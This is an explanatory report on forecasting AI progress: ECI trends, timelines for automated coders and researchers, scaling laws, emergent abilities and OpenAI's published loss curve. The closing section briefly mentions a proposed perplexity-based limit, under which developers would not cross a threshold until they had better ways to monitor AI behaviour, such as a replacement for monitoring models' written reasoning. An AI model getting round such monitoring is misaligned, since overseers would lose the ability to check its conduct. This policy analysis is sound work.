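When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the line was at 165.3 and the interval was 162.0 to 170.8. Lee gave Astra a score of 166, very close to the line. When Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, the line was at 167.9 and the upper limit of the interval was 173.9. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a score of 174 for Fable 5.2. Epoch rounds its published scores, so the model could be just above or just below the limit. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same eight days later, so the high score isn't unique to Anthropic.

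The scale has moved since September, which complicates the check. Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 by November. Fable 5.1 rose from 164 to 166, the score that Mantell and Stewart gave it in October. New benchmark results may explain part of the change. Epoch also adopted the method described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), and this moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average. If the same drift added two or three points to Fable 5.2's score, the model would have scored 171 or 172 on the September scale, well inside the interval.

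A high score was also more likely than Epoch's interval suggests. The record was 169, so the next record had to be higher than that, which put it above the line. Judging by the interval's shape, about one in ten models that beat 169 would also beat 173.9.

The choice of scale affects whether Anthropic's acceleration appears to have reached the public. If the frontier had risen at 29 points a year, the rate in METR's graph of Anthropic's models, it would have gone from Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in June to 169 in early September and 175 on 9 November. The November scores for Astra and Fable 5.2 are 169 and 174, almost exactly on that line. But Astra's original score was on the slower line, and Fable 5's score may have risen since September too. Adding both new models to the 13 behind Epoch's line raises its slope from 14.2 points a year to between 15.4 and 15.9, depending on which Astra score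 is used. Bogaart and colleagues are right to call Fable 5.2's score "just one data point".

### When the line bends

Forecasts for two or three years ahead depend much more on whether the pace changes. All the projections below start from 170 on 1 January 2027.

| Assumption | January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 14 points a year | 184 | 198 | 212 |
| The pace doubles every two years | 187 | 211 | 245 |
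| AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast | 194 | 218 | 242 |
| Compute grows more slowly | 181 | 191 | 202 |
| The pace falls back to 8 points a year | 178 | 186 | 194 |

The second row is an exponential trend, in which the yearly gain grows by a constant percentage. In the third row, the whole frontier speeds up by the amount that Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report.

The compute row assumes that growth in compute produces half of each year's ECI gain. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If growth in the compute available for training slowed from 2.5-fold to 1.6-fold a year, the growth rate would halve on a logarithmic scale, and the ECI would gain about 10.6 points a year instead of 14.2.

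The last row would fit a one-off gain from reinforcement learning. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it used a small share of their chips, but once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total compute.

After one year, these projections range from 178 to 194. Extending the edges of Epoch's interval by a year gives almost the same range, 179 to 193, so the choice of mechanism hardly matters for a forecast of January 2028. By January 2030, the gap between the highest and lowest projections is 51 points, more than the frontier has gained since GPT-4.

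The case for faster progress also depends on how much a gain in researchers' productivity speeds up the whole field. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares two estimates. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks that staff who are four times as productive would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic's estimate implies that even doubling the pace would take staff who are roughly 40 times as productive. A simple way to write the relationship is:

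speed-up of progress = (speed-up of labour)^e

Greenblatt's figures imply an e of about 0.40, and Anthropic's imply about 0.19. If AI made researchers 20 times as productive, progress would be 3.3 times as fast on Greenblatt's figures and 1.8 times as fast on Anthropic's. A forecaster who uses the higher value will expect research automation to accelerate itself much sooner.

Fitting a new slope to the last few models is riskier still. Anthropic tried this when Claude Mythos Preview scored well above its earlier trend. Placing the break in the trend at Claude Opus 4.5 gave a new pace of 28.8 points a year on Anthropic's version of the index, and moving it one model later, to Opus 4.6, raised the pace to 67.4. The faster pace would have taken Anthropic from about 161 in April to about 201 by 9 November. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index, and the difference between the two indexes is far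 too small to explain the gap of about 27 points.

### From a score to an event

We can't tell from a projected score of 184 whether a model could do a particular job. Hong found that the two models at the top of the ECI both failed to meet Epoch's standard for its own employees. The overall score can also rise mostly because of one skill. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, three points behind Fable 5.1.

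Forecasts of automation therefore need a defined event. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, uses three:

- Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
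- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: an AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

An Automated Coder could arrive well before a Superhuman AI Researcher, because someone still has to decide which experiments to run on the available chips. None of the three milestones requires robots, a public release or any effect on the rest of the economy.

### A simple model of coding automation

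Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a model of coding automation that fits on a line. It starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and assumes that the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubles at regular intervals:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates in August were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

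The starting uplift is the hardest number to estimate. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4. The staff surveys imply a doubling time of 3.6 months or less.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Extra speed doubles every 5 months | Every 3.6 months |
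|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | May 2029 | August 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | September 2027 | June 2027 |

Reasonable inputs therefore give dates almost two years apart, before allowing for any doubt about the 20-fold threshold or the exponential curve.

The full AI Futures Model also simulates how automation speeds up later progress. It originally predicted when an Automated Coder would arrive from METR's time horizons, which requires deciding how long a horizon is enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone makes the predicted date about six months earlier. At the same rate, the horizon would still need more than ten doublings to grow from an hour and a half in March 2026 to a working year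 of 2,000 hours, which would take until about August 2029. His median at the time was mid-2028, so he must have been expecting the doublings to get faster.

An August update added uplift and company revenue as alternative starting points, and all three starting points gave similar dates. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three describe the same few companies during the same boom, so they could easily be wrong together.

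### The November revision

In August, Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland gave very wide forecasts for when an Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, with a 10% chance by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Halstead's median was January 2029. Lifland's was January 2030, with a 90% chance by October 2070.

Three months later, Lifland and colleagues all expected the harder milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. *AI 2027* had placed that level five months later.

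They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reported gains in productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

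"Research taste" is skill at choosing what to investigate. Most of these methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their forecasts could be too late. The forecast in the second row could be too early because it uses self-reported productivity gains.

The February 2027 date needs the most caution. The AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different assumptions, and Lifland and colleagues kept only those in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In August, even Kokotajlo's version had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. The forecast therefore rests on combinations of assumptions that the forecasters had recently thought unlikely. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later.

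The methods also rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were only 1.3 times the old one. If AI were responsible for 80% of that speedup, calculated multiplicatively (so that 80% of a doubling is a factor of 1.7), it would contribute a factor of 1.23. That would remove much of the reason for moving the forecasts into 2027.

Anthropic's automation figures are also hard to extrapolate, because the result depends on the curve chosen and the last tenth of the work may be much harder to automate than the first. A straight line through Claude's share of the work in February (under 1%) and August (26%) reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% about a year later, while an S-shaped curve through the same points passes 90% by early 2027. Todd's extrapolation, which Mowshowitz quotes, has Claude leading internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly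 close to full automation by the end of that year.

### Panels, platforms and company targets

Expert panels and forecasting platforms gather a wider range of opinion, but they often ask about different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists. In its first results, from November 2025, the average expert expected about a quarter of the panel to judge in 2030 that the fastest of three scenarios had best matched reality. In that scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. These answers predate every model released in 2026, so they are more useful as a record of opinion before the latest advances than as a current forecast.

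Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, has a well-known question about when the first general AI system will arrive. To count, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. A company could automate all its research without building a system that can assemble a model car. The Metaculus date could therefore be years later than the date for a Superhuman AI Researcher even if the forecasters agree.

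Companies publish targets as well as predictions. In September, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI chose both milestones and decides when it has reached them. Such milestones can be modest. In October, after OpenAI had declared the intern goal met, its agents still failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

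Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes this as an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make the prediction testable and concludes that it probably won't come true. No public model is close enough to Amodei's description to confirm the prediction, though Anthropic may have better models in-house.

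### Fast capabilities and slow institutions

The main forecasts look closer together when each has its event beside it.

| Source | Event | Forecast or target |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Score of the next model to lead the ECI | 170 in January 2027 (166 to 176) |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* | AI able to automate all AI research | About even odds before 2028 |
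| Anthropic | Powerful AI | By early 2027 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Todd | Something like AGI | 3 to 4 years on current trends, 1 to 2 if they accelerate |

Todd made his estimate last spring, so the slower case falls in about 2029 or 2030. He and the other forecasters generally assume that nobody deliberately stops the work. Lifland and colleagues exclude a substantial slowdown, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers interruptions quite likely. If companies or governments paused development in 2027, a missed date would be weak evidence that the forecast of technical progress was wrong.

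In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as the November revision, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) often agree with these forecasters more about AI's capabilities than about its consequences. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. But they expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects, because firms have to change how they work before a new ability makes much difference.

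They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* supports this. It estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. On randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a third to half as long as on METR's. The same model's horizon could therefore be 40 to 60 times as long on the easily checked tasks as on the randomly selected ones.

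Whether this gap slows research automation depends on how much of AI research can be checked. Researchers can measure whether new code runs faster or a training method lowers a model's error. But someone has to choose which method to try, and a wrong choice can waste weeks of computing time.

The argument about institutions is strongest outside the AI companies. A hospital needs approval, training and insurance before it can hand work to an AI, whereas Anthropic can give its staff a new model the day the model passes internal checks. AI research could therefore be almost fully automated in 2027 while most workplaces change slowly for several years afterwards. The disagreement is about what would follow that automation. Lifland and colleagues expect automated research to produce far more capable systems quickly, which might find ways around some of the obstacles that slow people down. Kapoor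 and colleagues would expect many of those obstacles to remain.

### How past forecasts did

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made dated predictions that its authors later graded. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, full coding automation leads to superintelligence over the course of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would take 32 to 51 months, which puts it between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the authors moved their range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

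The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports averages between 58% and 66% over categories of prediction, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% over individual predictions. It favors the lower figures. The scenario overestimated AI's capability on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test on which scores rose surprisingly slowly. It overestimated AI's impact by more, since AI's estimated contribution to research speed was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point.

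Both errors then shrank or reversed. By August 2026 the authors estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and by November they thought AI was speeding up research more than the scenario had predicted. Revenue at the leading companies had also moved ahead of the scenario.

Forecasters who expected slower progress may have made the opposite mistake. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one either. If Lifland and colleagues' estimate of 1.7 is correct, Greenblatt's forecast was much too low, and the error was mainly about AI's impact on research. But Greenblatt was right if AI's true contribution is 1.23, which is at the low end of what METR considers plausible.

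Redwood's post on software tasks also reports having underestimated capability. The earlier expectation was that time horizons on easily checked tasks would be about four times those on METR's tasks, rather than 20 times, and the post calls a ratio well above 100 plausible. Expert panels have made similar mistakes on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, both AI experts and forecasters with strong track records gave less than a 10% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

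Other forecasts were wrong about the industry rather than the models. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The essay's author could have been right about the pace of progress at the frontier and still have badly misjudged who would have access to nearly the same abilities a few months later.

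Counts of hits and misses are less useful. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. A 48% success rate would be excellent for bold predictions and poor for safe ones. Without a probability for each prediction, a reader can't tell whether the forecasters were overconfident.

When recent capability forecasts have been wrong, they have mostly underestimated progress on tasks with checkable answers, although *AI 2027* overestimated 2025 progress on coding benchmarks. Forecasts of impact have erred in both directions, sometimes within a year. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August he moved it to November 2027. He and his *AI 2027* co-authors had earlier pushed their dates back after a slow 2025. Each revision was a sensible response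 to new evidence, but a median that moves by two years in eight months is a poor basis for a plan that depends on the date being right.

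## Predicting a model's abilities before it is trained

A trend over calendar time gives a rough idea of how good the best model will be next year, but a company planning a large training run needs a forecast for one particular model. It can make one from smaller models it has trained in the same way. The usual method is to predict the large model's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and then use the loss to predict the model's scores on tasks. Predictions of loss are usually accurate, but predictions of task scores often aren't.

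### Loss and perplexity

To measure loss, a developer takes text that wasn't in the training data and looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The developer then averages the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative logarithms would be 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss would be their average, 0.77.

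Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

The perplexity in this example is about 2.2, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity or cross-entropy, and journalists sometimes call it perplexity.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as developers use larger models and more text. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

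loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible error, which remains however large the model gets, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody could guess a stranger's phone number from the sentence before it. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to more than 400 models. They estimated that E was 1.69, A was 406.4, B was 410.7, α was 0.34 and β was 0.28. With those values, the formula gives these losses:

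| Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 | 13.2 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.13 | 8.4 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.91 | 6.8 |

Each row represents about 100 times as much compute as the one above it. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.45 and the next by only 0.22. The largest model in the study had about 16 billion parameters, so the last row is an extrapolation.

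A developer that always scales model size and data together can use a simpler formula that depends only on compute. Suppose three runs, each with ten times the compute of the last, reach losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.20. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.50 and the second by 0.30, 0.6 times as much. If the pattern continues, the next two will lower it by 0.18 and 0.11, so a model with 100 times the compute of the largest run should reach a loss of 1.91.

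If bad luck had raised the third result to 2.21, the forecast would have been 1.94. An error of 0.01 in one small run becomes 0.03 in the forecast, which is why developers train more than three small models. The estimate of the irreducible error would have moved even more, from 1.75 to 1.81. Hoffmann and colleagues' value is uncertain for similar reasons. When Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024, using data reconstructed from a graph in the paper, they got about 1.82 instead of 1.69.

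The forecast also assumes that the large model will use the same methods as the small ones. Better training data or a better design would put it on a different curve.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known test of this method. OpenAI very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on code from its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted the compute formula to models that each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results.

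OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's scores on part of HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate. On a logarithmic scale, going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%, so progress is visible even while a model fails nearly every attempt.

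This works only if the small models solve each problem at least occasionally. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Predictions for four of the other five were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The trend reversed on one task, Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can tell if a bet was worth taking, given the odds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model first sees examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, then has to judge a bet whose outcome doesn't match the odds. For example, someone accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $200, and happens to win. The bet was still a bad one, but models got such questions wrong more often as they got larger, perhaps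 because they had learned to judge by the outcome.

On one task, larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4, which did much better than all of them. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse. The GPT-4 Technical Report acknowledges that some capabilities remain hard to predict, and its successful predictions covered only problems that the smaller models could already sometimes solve.

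### Why task scores are harder to predict

Small models usually score close to zero on hard benchmarks. If four models of increasing size all score 0%, the fifth might score 0% or 40%, and the earlier scores don't help predict which. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give this as the main reason that forecasts of benchmark accuracy fail.

Task scores are also noisier than loss. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that accuracy on individual tasks varied considerably between snapshots of the same model, particularly for small models. A forecaster can easily mistake this noise for a trend.

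Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict because they depend on how much probability a model puts on each wrong option, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 30%. It answers correctly if the other three get 25%, 25% and 20%, but incorrectly if they get 35%, 20% and 15%. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how the model will divide the remaining probability among the wrong options.

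A model can even have a worse loss and a better score. According to *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), a more confident model gets a better perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. Suppose that on a test of yes-or-no questions, model A gets 80% right and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 80%, while model B gets 85% right but always gives its chosen answer 99%. B is more accurate, but its loss is worse (0.70, compared with 0.50 for A) because B is so confident when it is wrong.

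A close fit to past data doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used early snapshots of a seven-billion-parameter model to predict its score after about 18 times as much training. The test was HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Every curve fitted the early snapshots well, but the one based on loss overshot the final score by about nine percentage points, while the curve based on a measure designed for the task was off by about 0.3 points. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues, which found that most such curves don't extrapolate reliably.

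*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reached a more optimistic result. It plotted task performance against loss for models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of data, and all of them fell on a single curve. But it averaged accuracy over five fairly easy tasks. For harder ones, such as mathematics and coding, it measured how well the models predicted the text of a correct answer instead of their accuracy. Loss can therefore predict average performance well but still be a poor guide to whether a model will pass a particular difficult test.

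### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected many tasks on which models scored near chance over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply at larger sizes. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters. If abilities appear this way, a developer can't predict them by extrapolating from small models.

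Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule often creates the jump. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option highest. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, the GPT-3 models' scores improved smoothly.

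An employer who accepts only complete work sees the same effect. On a task with 50 steps, the jump can be large if each step succeeds or fails independently and one mistake ruins the result.

| Accuracy on each step | Average steps correct | Chance that all 50 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 61% |

With partial credit, the model's score rises by 10%, from 45 correct steps to 49.5, but with all-or-nothing scoring, its success rate rises more than a hundredfold. On a test of 100 such tasks, the model with 90% accuracy would most likely score zero, so the benchmark would not detect an ability the model already mostly had.

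Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about many of the reported jumps, and Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could hide gradual improvement. The jumps still matter, because a hacker who gets 49 of 50 steps right may not get into the system at all. A smooth measure is useful for forecasting only if someone finds it before the jump, and it may be unclear what counts as a step in a long agent task.

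The scoring rule doesn't explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks, even under continuous scoring, models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Hindsight Neglect is also hard to explain as a scoring effect, because accuracy fell steadily as models got larger, then rose with GPT-4.

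### Getting a signal from weaker models

Several groups have tried to predict more from weak models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) used about 100 public models instead of training new ones. Three underlying factors explained about 97% of the variation in the models' benchmark scores, and one of them, general ability, explained most of it. Developers differ in how much ability they get from a given amount of compute, but models with similar general ability tend to do similarly well on a particular task.

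Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to weaker models and used them to predict the performance of stronger ones. This worked well for several supposedly emergent abilities, and they also used standard benchmarks to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. The method takes little compute, but it assumes that future models will resemble past ones. A new training method could change the relationship between general ability and performance on a particular task.

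Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on the task, which makes an ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. They varied the amount of extra training to estimate when the ability would appear without it. In some cases they accurately predicted whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. If the compute in the largest training runs grew 2.5-fold a year, that would give about 18 months' warning.

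Van Adrichem and colleagues instead gave the models hints, either by showing them only the beginning of a worked solution to each problem or by hiding some of its words. This let them measure how accuracy changed with model size and hint size, and extrapolate to a large model with no hint. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, models without hints scored near zero until their training used about 10^22 arithmetic operations. With half the solution's words visible, models trained with less than a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%.

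In another version, a stronger model influenced each token the weaker model chose. Van Adrichem and colleagues used only models trained with at most 10^20 operations to forecast the GSM8K accuracy of a model trained with 10^23. Their forecast was within three points of the true accuracy, 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law's forecast was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low after they added models trained with up to 10^22 operations. Across all the model families and benchmarks in their main results, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

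That is a large improvement, but the main results leave out tests on which even the largest model scored zero, so they can't show how often the method would raise a false alarm. Hints also have to come from a worked solution or a stronger model, which is easy to arrange for school mathematics but harder for an ability that nobody has demonstrated yet, such as a new kind of cyberattack.

Performance on agent tasks is closest to what most forecasters want to know. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) tested six forecasting methods on 38 past models. For frontier agents, it used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which comes from people's choices between pairs of answers, and then used the rating to predict its benchmark score. It forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test,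 and agents with little special tuning would score 54%.

Anthropic reported a score of about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast for the best agents was about six points too high. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that it would be too low, because their method ignored recent gains from longer reasoning. That error is small for a forecast about a year ahead, but near the top of a benchmark it can reflect a big difference in ability. It could also mean that some of the remaining problems were faulty.

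### Reinforcement learning

Pretraining laws don't directly apply to reinforcement learning, which doesn't mainly aim to improve a model's predictions of ordinary text. Researchers have therefore looked for separate formulas. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve with a ceiling:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint / compute)^steepness)

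Researchers fitted a curve to the first half of a training run that took 100,000 GPU-hours and accurately predicted the second half. The forecast was for new problems of the same kind as those in training, and it covered only a doubling of compute, whereas OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered at least a 10,000-fold increase.

Extrapolating further is hard because very different curves can start out almost the same. Suppose a model scores 20% before reinforcement learning, and compare two curves that both have a steepness of 1. A curve with a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours starts out almost the same as one with a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint of 20,000 GPU-hours.

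| GPU-hours | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| 2,000 | 26.7% | 27.3% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 86.7% |

Ordinary noise would hide the difference between the first two rows. A developer that stopped at 2,000 GPU-hours couldn't tell whether the model would eventually solve about half the problems or nearly all of them.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two such formulas on models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics up to about twice the compute used to fit the formulas, but less so for coding and planning. Training on mathematics also had unpredictable effects on other tasks. After a Qwen model and a Gemma model were trained on the same problems, their scores on many of these tasks moved in opposite directions, so results from one developer's model may not apply to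 another's.

Formulas for reinforcement learning can still help with planning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) used them to choose the settings for a larger game-playing agent, which then set a record of 54.0% on the survival game Craftax. That agent wasn't a language model, and a game with clear rewards is an easier case than general office work.

### Computation spent on answering

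A reasoning model's score also depends on how much computation it uses for each answer. Developers usually plot this on a graph with a logarithmic axis for computation, where a straight line means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying the computation by the same factor. If ten times the computation raises a score from 40% to 50%, reaching 60% takes 100 times the original amount.

A straight line on such a graph is weak evidence that a model is reasoning well. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. Ten attempts will solve it about 10% of the time, 100 attempts about 63% of the time and 1,000 attempts almost always. The full curve is S-shaped, but its middle can look straight, as if each tenfold increase in attempts brought the same gain. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that OpenAI's graphs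 for o1 therefore couldn't show how much better o1 was than simple repetition, although its author guesses that o1 was better.

Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often made a model more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. On one planning task, where the original model rarely succeeded, both rates rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% over 1,024. A forecast of a model's score therefore needs to specify how much computation the model will use and whether it can check its answers.

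### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in predicting text is key to understanding progress in AI, and that developers should use perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. OpenAI had hesitated to publish the losses because they show competitors where it stands.

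The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. These figures are log-perplexities, so perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2. The losses are much lower than the values in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, at least partly because OpenAI measured them on its own code, which is more repetitive than ordinary writing.

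Most of the fall in loss is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line with one break to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The ECI, by contrast, sped up with the first reasoning models in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was hardly moving, and the public frontier then stayed close to a straight line until at least last summer.

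The new rate could be partly an artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI used little test data and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this. A larger share of code in the newer models' training data could also lower their loss on code more than on other text. Even so, a sevenfold change is too large to dismiss without evidence of a specific fault.

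Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss for each token. OpenAI's loss was 0.8 last month and would reach 0.70 by about July 2027 at the recent rate, or in 2031 at the old rate. But Pachocki doesn't know what the new capabilities will be. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the graph by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

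### A limit based on perplexity

Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a replacement for today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

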